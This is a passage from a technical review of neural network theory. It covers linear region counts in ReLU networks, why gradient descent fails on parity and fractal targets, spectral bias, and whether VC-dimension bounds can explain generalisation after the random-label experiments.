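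That argument assumes wide layers, and it fails for very narrow ones. In *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, Joyce and Verschelde (2025) computed every region of some tiny random networks with two inputs. Networks with six layers of five units averaged 118 regions, well below 30²/2 = 450. With four units per layer, going from three layers to six raised the average from 42 to 62, whereas doubling the units in a single-layer network would nearly quadruple its regions. In networks this narrow, stacking units in several layers apparently produces fewer regions than putting them all in one layer.

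Joyce and Verschelde also tried skip connections, which add an early layer's output to the input of a later layer. In untrained networks with six layers of five units, these raised the average count from 118 to 207. They conclude that skip connections make a network inherently more expressive. But an average over random weights measures typical behavior rather than capacity, and they note that the upper bound on the count is the same with or without the connections.

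An average can also hide rare cases. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that the effect of depth shows up in how much the number of regions varies between random draws of the weights. With one hidden layer, nearly every choice of weights gives the same number.

### What training does to the count

Training could in principle steepen the slopes or line up the biases, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that their proof doesn't rule this out. The bound would become useless if C_grad or C_bias grew without limit, so they counted regions during training. Their method adds units one at a time, starting from the first layer, and checks which existing regions each new unit cuts. This gives an exact count on a line or a plane.

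The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as 28-by-28 greyscale images. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of units, N, dipped early in training, then recovered, and it stayed within a small factor of its starting value for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). These networks classified 95 to 98 per cent of new digits correctly, so training had succeeded despite the low counts. On planes through the data, the count started near N²/2 and dipped and recovered in the same way.

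They also measured the distance from a typical input to the nearest region boundary, which on average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. This distance is closely related to local complexity, the density of boundaries near the data. Other researchers have since compared local complexity with test error.

Hanin and Rolnick tested whether the networks formed few regions because recognising digits doesn't require many. They gave networks with three layers of 32 units two tasks on which extra regions should help. In the first, they replaced a fraction of the MNIST labels with random ones, which forced the network to memorise individual images. The number of regions along a line rose slightly as they randomised more labels, but stayed close to the predicted 96. In the second, the network had to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane. The count started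 at about 4,608 and rose more when there was more to memorise, but again only by a small factor. At the hardest setting, training failed. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the starting weights didn't increase the count much either.

More recent counts show somewhat larger changes. Qi and colleagues trained networks on two easily learned patterns, a pair of interlocking crescents and five classes arranged in rings. After 100 epochs, the networks had between 1.5 and 2.3 times as many regions as at the start. For example, a network with three layers of 64 units went from 4,113 regions to 8,579 on the rings.

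The training objective can change the number of regions by more than the 2019 experiments suggested. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained the same encoder in several ways and counted regions on a plane through three images. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier ended with 12,817 regions, while SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same image, ended with 4,297. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the classifier ended with 78,178 and SimCLR with 8,080. Even a tenfold difference is small next to the gap of several thousandfold between the realised and maximum counts for three layers of 32 units.

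### Sixteen pieces and 144 units

A low count would matter less if networks could produce extra pieces whenever a task required them. Qi and colleagues tested this with one-input target functions made of a known number of straight pieces. They used networks with three layers of equal width, in sizes up to 192 units, and trained each size three times. They counted a run as successful if the output always stayed within 0.02 of the target.

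| Pieces in the target | Units needed in theory, at least | Smallest size at which every run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 108 |
| 8 | 3 | 150 |
| 12 | 4 | 138 |
| 16 | 5 | 144 |
| 24 | 6 | none |
| 32 | 7 | none |

The theoretical bound for three layers of 64 units is 274,625 pieces, but no run at that size or smaller fit a target with 24. Part of the gap comes from the theory, since five units might not be enough to form the particular 16-piece target. But someone who knew that target could build it by hand with about 16 units in a single layer. The thresholds are rough, as the dip from 150 to 138 shows, and longer training or a looser tolerance might lower them.

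The networks probably didn't fail for lack of pieces. By Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, a random network with 144 units has about 144 pieces along the whole line, nine times the target's 16, although only some of them fall inside the relevant interval. Training still has to put the joints in the right places and give each piece the right slope, and the number of available pieces doesn't measure how hard that is.

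### Do harder tasks leave fewer regions?

Qi and colleagues also report a stranger effect, which they call expressivity saturation. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, and counted every region inside the square from −1 to 1 on each axis. The count started at about 1,151, which is lower than 4,608 because 4,608 is an estimate for the whole plane. They then varied the number of points and averaged five runs for each number.

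| Points to memorise | Regions at epoch 10,000 | Multiple of the starting count |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 3,929 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 452 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 0.06 |

According to them, making the task more complex can sharply reduce the number of regions in a trained network, even though the maximum possible number stays the same. They present this only as an association seen in small networks with random labels.

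A simpler explanation is that training failed at the two largest sizes. Qi and colleagues' pictures show that with 10,000 points the network formed no effective boundary between the two labels, and a network whose output is nearly constant needs few regions. To fit those points, the network would have had to store more than four random labels for each of its roughly 2,250 weights. Hanin and Rolnick's network also failed to learn at its hardest setting. When training clearly worked, as on the crescents and rings, the number of regions went up.

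Qi and colleagues' main runs used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. When they repeated the 5,000-point experiment with ordinary gradient descent on small batches of data, the network ended with 962 regions instead of 452. They describe this network as collapsed too, but 962 is only 16 per cent below the starting count. Since changing the optimiser more than doubled the final number of regions, the difficulty of the labels probably doesn't determine that number by itself.

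Hanin and Rolnick had also used Adam to train a network with three layers of 32 units on 5,000 randomly labelled points, and its number of regions increased slightly. Unlike in the other experiment, they used larger batches and did not restrict the count to the same square. Still, training on 5,000 random labels evidently doesn't by itself make a network lose its regions.

A shortage of weights doesn't fully explain the small number of regions either. Qi and colleagues tried networks with a skip connection and up to 64 units per layer. With 10,000 points, the widest network had almost one weight per label but still ended with only 98 regions, which suggests a problem with the training procedure.

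The runs also differed in how many updates they received, because an epoch with more points contains more batches, but this doesn't explain the fall. The count was 2,139 after about 35,000 updates with 200 points, and only 41 after about 31,000 updates with 10,000 points.

A fall from 1,151 regions to 68 inside the square could exaggerate the loss over the whole plane. Multiplying every bias in a network by ten, for example, stretches the whole pattern of regions tenfold. No region disappears, but most of the boundaries near the edge of the square move out of it.

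Failed training better explains the 5,000- and 10,000-point runs. The decline between 500 and 2,000 points is harder to interpret. It could be the effect that Qi and colleagues propose, or the network could have fitted a smaller share of its labels as points were added. Comparing runs with the same training accuracy would help separate these explanations. "Saturation" is a misleading name for either one. The network formed 3,929 regions for 500 points, so it had not run out of regions when it formed 68 for 10,000.

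### The shape of the regions

A network with few regions could still be complicated if each region had an intricate shape. Fan, Huang and colleagues measured how intricate the shapes are in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) by counting each region's faces, or flat sides. A region can have up to one face for each unit in the network.

Fan and colleagues trained a 40-unit network to predict the risk to COVID-19 patients from five yes-or-no facts about their health, and found no region with more than 22 faces. They also trained a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. They estimated its face counts by sending out rays in random directions from 200 random points and recording which boundary each ray hit first. They found about 1,677 faces per region, out of a possible 26,796. They interpret these results as evidence of a bias towards simple functions,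 and regard the simple shapes of regions as more convincing evidence than a low number of regions.

But almost any network has regions with few faces, whatever it has learned. The case of straight lines in a plane shows why. If m lines all cross one another at different points, each line is divided into m segments, and each segment is a side of two regions. That makes 2m² sides shared among (m² + m + 2)/2 regions, so the average number of sides is

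$$\frac{4m^2}{m^2+m+2}$$

which is always below 4. It is 2.6 for three lines and 3.96 for 96.

In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) prove that the average region of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs has at most 2d faces, for any depth, any width and almost any weights. They do this by removing units one at a time, starting with the last layer, and tracking how many regions and faces disappear. Fan and colleagues had proved similar bounds only for special cases, such as networks without biases. Fan and colleagues had also built networks with very complicated regions, but their construction for a high average number of faces makes many boundaries pass through a single point, which happens for almost no choice of weights.

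The measurements are close to what this geometry requires. Muthivhi and van Zyl found about 3.5 sides per region on their planes for every training method, including the two whose counts differed threefold. For 784 inputs, the limit on the average is 1,568, close to the 1,677 that Fan and colleagues estimated for LeNet-5. The small excess doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks and random points land more often in large regions. Gaines and Bi also prove that every region has at least d faces if the first layer has at least d units. The average for such a network with 784 inputs must therefore lie between 784 and 1,568, both before and after training.

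Simple regions are therefore poor evidence that training prefers simple functions. Each of the twenty-fold function's million pieces is an interval with at most two ends, the simplest shape a region can have, but the function as a whole oscillates rapidly.

### What a count on a plane leaves out

Two networks with the same number of regions can still compute very different functions. The boundaries in a one-layer network are straight, while those in a deeper network bend where they meet a boundary from an earlier layer. Eldan and Shamir's proof that two hidden layers can do far more than one doesn't depend on counting regions. So even if a trained deep network has only as many regions as a shallow one, it may be using depth in some other way. However, Hanin and Rolnick cite work by Ba and Caruana showing that people can often train a shallow network to imitate a deep one. This suggests that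 many learned functions don't need the depth of the network that learned them.

The counts also come from small networks, mostly on lines and planes. Qi and colleagues note that exact counting is computationally intractable in general, even for shallow networks, so nobody can simply repeat these experiments on a large model. Over the whole space of images, the theorem doesn't rule out a network that uses its full capacity, because with 784 inputs and only 96 units, its bound is 2⁹⁶, the maximum count.

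Even a small network can divide a large input space into an enormous number of regions. Joyce and Verschelde trained networks with three layers of 32 units on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, about 7 of the 10,000 test images fell in the same region as any of the 50,000 training images.

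## Why does gradient descent miss functions the network can represent?

Training can fail even when a network has far more capacity than the task needs, as when Qi and colleagues' networks failed to fit a function with 24 straight pieces. Sometimes the gradient contains almost no information about the target. In other cases the information is there, but the error in parts of the function shrinks so slowly that training never finishes.

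### A hidden parity

The standard example of missing information is parity. Each input is a string of n bits, and the correct answer is whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of positions, unknown to the learner, is odd or even. The learner sees random strings with their answers and has to predict the answers for new strings.

A small network can compute this parity. Let s be the number of ones in the hidden positions. For three positions, the three-unit network worked out by hand earlier is enough, because with s as its input it outputs 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each further position takes one more unit, and the output weights keep alternating between −2 and 2. One hidden layer of 30 units can therefore compute any parity of 30 bits.

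The data also contain enough information to identify the subset. Each example gives one equation about which positions are in it, and with 30 bits, 40 random examples almost always leave a single solution. A computer can solve these equations instantly by elimination.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tried gradient-based training on parities of n-bit inputs. Their network had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, which is more than enough to represent every parity. Its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing.

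### What the gradient reveals

To explain the failure, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compared the gradients for different hidden subsets. Let h be the target, with value 1 when the count is even and −1 when it is odd, and let f be the network's output. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over all inputs, its gradient is

$$\nabla R_h(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[f\,\nabla f\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[h\,\nabla f\big]$$

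Only the last term depends on the hidden subset. For each weight, it contains the correlation between h and the derivative of the output with respect to that weight.

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. No function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once. If its mean square is 1, its squared correlations with all 2^n parities add up to 1, so on average each is 1/2^n. Adding up over the weights gives

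$$\text{average over } h \text{ of }\;\big\|\mathbb{E}[h\,\nabla f]\big\|^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f\|^2}{2^n}$$

For n = 30, the denominator is about a billion. Its square root is 32,768, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically 1/32,768 the size of the derivative on a single example. For n = 100, the fraction is about 1/10^15.

In practice, people estimate the gradient from a batch of random examples, which adds noise. With b examples, the noise is about 1/√b of the size of a single-example derivative. Reducing it to 1/32,768 of that size would take about a billion examples at every step, as many as there are possible inputs.

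This calculation holds for any architecture, so adding units or layers doesn't help, and it doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture about computation. Because the subset is drawn at random from all 2^n, the result covers nearly every parity, not just a rare worst case. Parities of a few bits are the exception. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three positions out of 30, so the same reasoning allows the informative part of the gradient to be as large as 1/64 for those parities.

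The problem also arises when the inputs aren't bits. An earlier theorem of Shamir's covers smoothly distributed inputs and targets that apply a periodic function, such as a sine, to a weighted sum of the inputs. If the direction of the weights is hidden and the function oscillates rapidly, the gradient again contains very little information about that direction.

### What small batches can change

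Abbe and Sandon point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that this argument doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) must fail. SGD computes each step from a few examples. The gradient on a single example can reveal that example's bits and answer, which averaging over a large batch hides. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from a list of single-example gradients.

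Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ in the gradient. If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm, which sees only approximate averages over the data source and provably can't learn parities efficiently. With a rounding error of 1/1,024, the first condition holds for batches of up to 127 examples and the second for batches much larger than a few million.

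The networks in the proof are unusual in that they extract individual examples from the gradients and internally run another learning algorithm, such as elimination. The guarantee does not cover an ordinary network with ordinary random weights, and that kind of network failed in the 2017 experiment.

### Can deep networks learn the functions that need depth?

One hidden layer can compute parity, so parity doesn't require depth. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) tests whether training can exploit depth, using fractals such as the Cantor set. To build this set, we remove the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After 40 rounds, about a trillion intervals remain. Positive examples lie in these intervals and negative examples in the gaps.

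A deep network can fold the copies on top of one another, much like Telgarsky's network. For 40 rounds, 80 hidden layers of 10 units are enough, while a single hidden layer needs about a trillion units.

Whether training succeeds depends on which gaps contain the negative examples. If many lie in the wide gaps from the early rounds, even a shallow network can classify much of the data correctly. The hardest case is when they all lie in the gaps from the last round. The intervals left after 20 rounds cover only 0.03 per cent of the line, so a random network with 96 joints probably has none inside them. If so, the network's output on each interval is a straight line. The positive and negative examples there have the same average position, so their contributions to the gradient cancel.

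For a 40-round set of this kind, a network with 80 hidden layers of 32 units could represent the target perfectly, but the theorem implies that its gradient is exactly zero for at least 95 per cent of random starting weights. The example is extreme because each interval is about 10^−19 wide, too narrow for standard double-precision arithmetic to resolve near 1.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 examples from fractals in the plane, each built in five rounds. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks were more accurate and used their weights more efficiently. Accuracy fell drastically when most of the negative examples were in the finest gaps. For one fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, the location of the negative examples made no difference to sufficiently wide networks, perhaps because five rounds produce relatively few pieces. Malach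 and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that if shallow networks can do almost no better than chance on a task, gradient-based training will fail on it for networks of any depth.

In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved that if even very wide networks with two hidden layers can't weakly approximate a target, gradient descent on a network of any depth barely improves on its starting loss in any feasible number of steps. A class of networks weakly approximates a target if some network in the class beats a trivial predictor by a margin that isn't vanishingly small.

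Telgarsky's twenty-fold function shows why. Labelling its high parts 1 and its low parts −1 divides the line into about a million stripes. Each component of the gradient depends on the correlation between these labels and some function of the input. With standard starting weights, that function changes by at most some amount L per unit of input. Its average changes by at most L/2²⁰ between neighbouring stripes, so the contributions from opposite labels almost cancel. The total correlation is at most L/2²¹, less than half a millionth of L.

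The general proof uses the fact that networks with two hidden layers can approximate any function that changes slowly enough. If none of those networks correlates with the target function, the components of the gradient can't correlate with it either. The functions that show the greatest advantage of depth may therefore be ones that deep networks can't learn by gradient descent.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are uniform, that their number is fixed, and that gradient descent uses the exact average over them, not a sample. SGD is harder to analyse because, on specially built networks, it can imitate other algorithms. The proof also needs smooth activation functions, though Malach and colleagues expect it to extend to ReLU. The targets must be extremely steep, which few practical tasks are likely to require.

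Weak approximation also requires little accuracy, so the theorem is compatible with a task on which shallow networks score 55 per cent and deep ones 99 per cent. The evenly spread fractals are a milder example. The theorem also doesn't rule out learning Eldan and Shamir's radial function, because networks with one hidden layer seem able to approximate it weakly. Malach and colleagues leave open whether deeper networks can learn it to high accuracy.

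A good shallow approximation doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will succeed either, as parity shows. Malach and colleagues prove that a statistical-query algorithm can do better than chance on a class of targets exactly when a linear combination of a modest number of fixed features can. No modest set of features works for all parities.

### How an easy part can reveal a hard one

Some functions containing long parities are nevertheless easy to learn. If we write bits as 1 and −1, the parity of several bits is their product. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared a product of ten bits with a sum of increasingly long products:

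$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$$

They call this sum a staircase. They trained the same network, with five ReLU layers of 40 units, on each target using 30 input bits. It made no progress on the single product but learned the staircase almost perfectly, including the same ten-bit product as its last term. The terms appeared in the network's output in order of length.

The early terms make the later ones easier to find. At the start, the gradient clearly shows that x₁ matters. Once the network has learned x₁, it has to find only one more bit to learn x₁x₂, and the same is true of each later term. A product of four bits on its own has no simpler terms to learn first, so training has to find all four bits together. With d inputs, the product's initial correlation with the gradient is of the order of d^(−3/2), or about 0.001 for d = 100.

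Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a measure of difficulty called the leap. Put the target's terms in the best possible order and count how many new bits each term introduces. The leap is the largest of these numbers. They conjecture that SGD with fresh examples needs on the order of d^(leap−1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. For 100 input bits, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

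| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂…x₈ | 4 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂…x₈ | 8 | 100 trillion |

Adding a four-bit term to the eight-bit product makes the target longer but, by this estimate, a hundred million times faster to learn. Capacity can't account for the difference. Abbe and colleagues note that the four-bit staircase and the four-bit product are about equally hard to approximate and need similar amounts of data if computation is unlimited. They differ in how hard it is to find the relevant bits.

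In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units was trained on 100-bit inputs to fit a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next term. Kernel methods can't benefit from this order because they combine fixed features linearly. Any kernel method needs on the order of d^4 features or examples for a four-bit staircase, just as it does for the four-bit product.

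The proofs cover less than the experiments. The 2021 theorem guarantees that a network can learn staircases in polynomial time, but it applies to a network whose units square their inputs and are trained one at a time, layer by layer. The 2023 theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs and a modified form of SGD that trains the layers separately. The general leap formula remains a conjecture, and it excludes some rare combinations of coefficients.

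### Low frequencies first

A product of many bits changes sign whenever one of them flips, so it acts like a very high-frequency wave. Gradient descent is usually slow to learn such waves, even when it can learn them. Rahaman and colleagues called this tendency to learn low frequencies first spectral bias, and tested it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) with sums of ten sine waves. The networks fitted the lowest frequencies first, even when the highest had ten times the amplitude. Small random changes to the weights also damaged the high-frequency components most.

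*Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) works out an especially simple case. The initial error splits into components, and at each step of size ε, component j shrinks by a constant factor:

$$\text{error}_j(t)=(1-2\varepsilon\lambda_j)^t\;\text{error}_j(0)$$

In this model, λ falls as the fourth power of the frequency, so a wave that oscillates twice as fast takes about 16 times as many steps to learn. The twenty-fold function has 524,288 peaks, and a wave with that many would take almost 10^23 times as many steps as a wave with one peak.

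Cao, Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with many more weights than examples in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019). How quickly a network learns each component of the target function depends on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, smoother components are easier to learn.

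Slow components may also help explain why training fits piecewise-linear curves so poorly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied a linear network trained to find where the slope of such a curve changes, given n points on it. They found that plain gradient descent needs at least on the order of n^3.5 steps, or ten million for 100 points if we ignore constants. Using a different architecture for the same task, or rescaling the problem, can make training much faster without adding expressive power.

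Spectral bias appears in modern image classifiers as well as in toy problems. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found it in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10, changes that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near examples of each class.

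The bias is a problem in other applications, such as solving differential equations, where engineers often need fine detail. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes that conventional iterative solvers work in the opposite order, reducing fine-scale errors first. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) lists common remedies, such as feeding the network sines and cosines of the input or using sine waves as activation functions.

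These remedies work because the preference depends partly on how the data is presented to the network. According to *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026), very deep networks whose training is close to linear first learn the main patterns of variation in their inputs. With ordinary inputs, these patterns are usually low frequencies. But in a toy example with different input features, frequencies near a selected value were learned before lower ones.

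### Hard targets without bad minima

Gradient descent can't learn some targets, such as parity, but we can't infer from parity how often practical tasks resemble those targets. Deep networks learn many practical tasks well, so evidently many don't. This may be because the loss on these tasks has no bad local minima, which are points where the loss is too high but every small change to the weights increases it.

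In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a tree tensor network, a simplified model made of trainable operations arranged in a tree. Each operation combines the outputs of the branches below it and is linear in each one. These networks can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity, so the class includes functions that gradient descent can't learn in a polynomial number of steps.

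Furman and colleagues prove that, for any target the network can represent, every local minimum is a global one, provided no smaller set of weights computes the same function. Even without that condition, some path leads from every imperfect solution to a better one without increasing the loss. Because this is equally true of easy and hard targets, bad local minima can't explain why some targets are harder to learn.

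One proposed explanation is that training encounters very flat saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. For the parity of n bits, there is one where every operation has uniform weights, which has been described as a half-learned state. Within a small distance r of it, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). For 32 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is 10^−17 times the constant. The calculation shows how flat the surface can be, but not that training usually gets stuck there.

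Ordinary networks can also have bad minima. The theorem requires a network without loops, squared loss and a target that the network can represent exactly. Furman and colleagues show that bad minima can appear when these conditions fail.

### Equal size, unequal difficulty

Targets can also differ in difficulty when none is designed to make training fail. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained a student network on the outputs of a teacher network. A student with at least as many units as the teacher can represent it exactly, so any failure must come from training.

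They compared teacher networks of equal size whose units were arranged in three ways. In the first, the input weights pointed in directions as different as possible, and half the output weights were positive and half negative. In the second, the weights were chosen randomly in the usual way. In the third, the input weights all pointed in directions within a narrow cone, and all the output weights were positive. In almost all the experiments, student networks matched the widely spread teachers most often and the narrow-cone teachers least often. The pattern also appeared with smooth activation functions.

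Some students failed because units drifted until their joints lay outside the data, where they could no longer add a bend. This happened more often with the narrow-cone teachers. In other failed runs, every unit still had a joint within the data, but the student settled in a bad minimum. This was more common with the widely spread teachers.

Sandbrink and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two units and output weights that adjust instantly. They found no bad minima when both of the teacher's output weights were positive, even though the arrangement that was hardest in practice also had positive output weights. When the weights had opposite signs, there were minima where both student units copied the same teacher unit. Because the simplified model had no biases and unlimited data, no unit could drift out of range. The minima of an idealised problem can therefore be a misleading guide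 to which targets are harder to learn.

A student succeeded only if its loss fell below 10^−18. A student that failed could still have been accurate enough for most purposes, so these success rates may exaggerate the practical differences. Still, more students matched their teachers when Sandbrink and colleagues raised the learning rate of the output weights or lowered that of the biases, although neither change affected which functions the students could represent.

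## Why do networks that can fit random labels still generalise?

The same architecture, trained with the same settings, can learn to recognise photographs or memorise random labels for them. Its capacity is the same in both cases, so capacity can't explain why only the network trained on the correct labels does well on new photographs. Something else must steer training towards functions that generalise when the data allow it. Theorists disagree about whether long-standing guarantees already explain why such a bias works.

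### From counting functions to counting labellings

The classical link from capacity to generalisation starts with luck. If we choose one yes-or-no function before seeing any data, its error rate on 50,000 random examples will almost certainly be within a percentage point of its true error rate. If we look at the data first and pick the best of many functions, the winner may owe its low training error to chance. For a family of M functions and n examples, the following holds for every function in the family at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

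$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network's weights can vary continuously, so M is infinite. We can instead count the labellings that the functions produce. A family of functions shatters a set of points if it contains a function for every possible yes-or-no labelling of them. Its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, straight lines in the plane can separate the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Lines can't shatter any other set of four points either, so their VC dimension is 3.

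For a network with one input, the number of linear regions limits the VC dimension. By a crossing count like Telgarsky's, a function with t straight pieces can't give alternating labels to t + 2 points, so the VC dimension is at most t + 1. For deep networks, this limit can be far above the true VC dimension. Ten layers of 32 units allow up to 33¹⁰ pieces, or about 1.5 quadrillion, but the network has only 9,601 weights to arrange them.

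Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, get a tighter upper bound on VC dimension by counting regions in the space of weights. They fix m inputs and let the weights vary. Within each region, every unit stays on or off for each input, so the outputs are polynomials in the weights and can produce only a limited number of sign patterns. The total number of labellings therefore grows as a power of m. Shattering m points requires 2^m labellings, so the network cannot shatter them once m is large enough. For the ten-layer network, their formula gives a VC dimension of at most about a million.

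If d(W, L) is the largest VC dimension of any ReLU network with W weights and L layers (counting the output layer), Bartlett and colleagues show that

$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\;\le\;d(W,L)\;\le\;C\,WL\log W$$

for some constants c and C. The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because a single weight can store several labels. For instance, the binary number 0.1011 stores the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1, and later layers can read off whichever digit the input asks for. One of their constructions has eight layers, about 1.02 million weights and a VC dimension of at least 10 million.

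### A million weights and 50,000 images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units could be trained on the simpler task of telling the animals from the vehicles. If we crop the images to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values each, the network has 2,352 inputs and 1,730,561 weights. The formula of Bartlett and colleagues then gives a VC dimension of at most about 116 million.

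A standard form of the VC guarantee bounds the generalisation gap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\,\ln\frac{4\,\Pi(2n)}{\delta}}$$

where Π(2n) is the largest number of labellings the family can give to 2n points. A limit of 116 million doesn't rule out any labelling of 100,000 points, so we have to set Π(2n) to 2^100,000. With δ = 0.05, the gap is then at most 3.3. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty. To get the bound below 0.1 with a VC dimension of 116 million, we would need about a trillion images.

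The formula is also very loose. With 50,000 examples, it gives a useful bound of 0.08 for straight lines on two features, but 1.3 for a linear classifier on all 2,352 inputs, which guarantees nothing. The formula's failure to guarantee anything for the deep network might therefore reflect its looseness more than anything about deep learning. But a well-known experiment showed that a tighter formula of the same kind wouldn't help.

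### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then trained them again with the same images and settings but with every label replaced by a random one. The results below are for networks without explicit regularisation, which means techniques added to prevent overfitting, such as penalising large weights.

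| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

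Every network trained on random labels, including the convolutional networks Inception and AlexNet, memorised nearly the whole training set and did no better than guessing on new images.

A capacity bound depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, so it is the same for both runs. To hold for the random-label run, it must be at least about 90 percentage points, however the capacity is calculated. It therefore can't guarantee the 14-point gap that Inception had on the true labels.

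Capacity doesn't explain the differences between the networks either. Inception and the network with three layers of 512 have similar numbers of weights, and both can memorise the training set. But when they are trained on the true labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is 14 points for Inception and 48 for the other network.

Capacity still doesn't explain generalisation if we count only the functions that training can reach, because training also reached the memorising functions. It needed no adjustment to do so and took only a small constant factor longer. Much smaller networks had trouble fitting thousands of random labels, but networks of this size evidently don't. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, the networks fitted those too. On ImageNet, an Inception network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on more than a million random labels from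 1,000 classes.

Regularisation doesn't make the classical account work. With the true ImageNet labels, the network's test accuracy was 77.8 per cent with all the regularisers on and 59.8 per cent with all of them off. That drop is substantial, but 59.8 per cent is still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. With two regularisers on, the network still fitted 91 per cent of the random labels. In one exception, on CIFAR-10, AlexNet failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues penalised large weights.

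They also proved that memorising takes few weights. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct points in d dimensions. The construction projects the points onto a line so that no two coincide, then gives each point a ReLU unit that switches on just before it. The leftmost point activates only one unit, so that unit's output weight can be set to match the point's label. The next point activates two units, and the second unit's output weight corrects the remaining error, and so on along the line. For the 50,000 cropped images, this takes 102,352 weights.

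### Did the experiment end classical theory?

Researchers were still arguing in 2026 about how much the experiment had ruled out. Some think it effectively ended attempts to explain deep learning by showing that the whole family of networks is in some sense simple. Others think the field had neglected older guarantees that the experiment doesn't undermine.

The experiment doesn't contradict any theorem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical results guarantee good generalisation when the family is simple enough, a condition large networks don't meet. A learner without this guarantee may still do well on the kinds of data people actually have.

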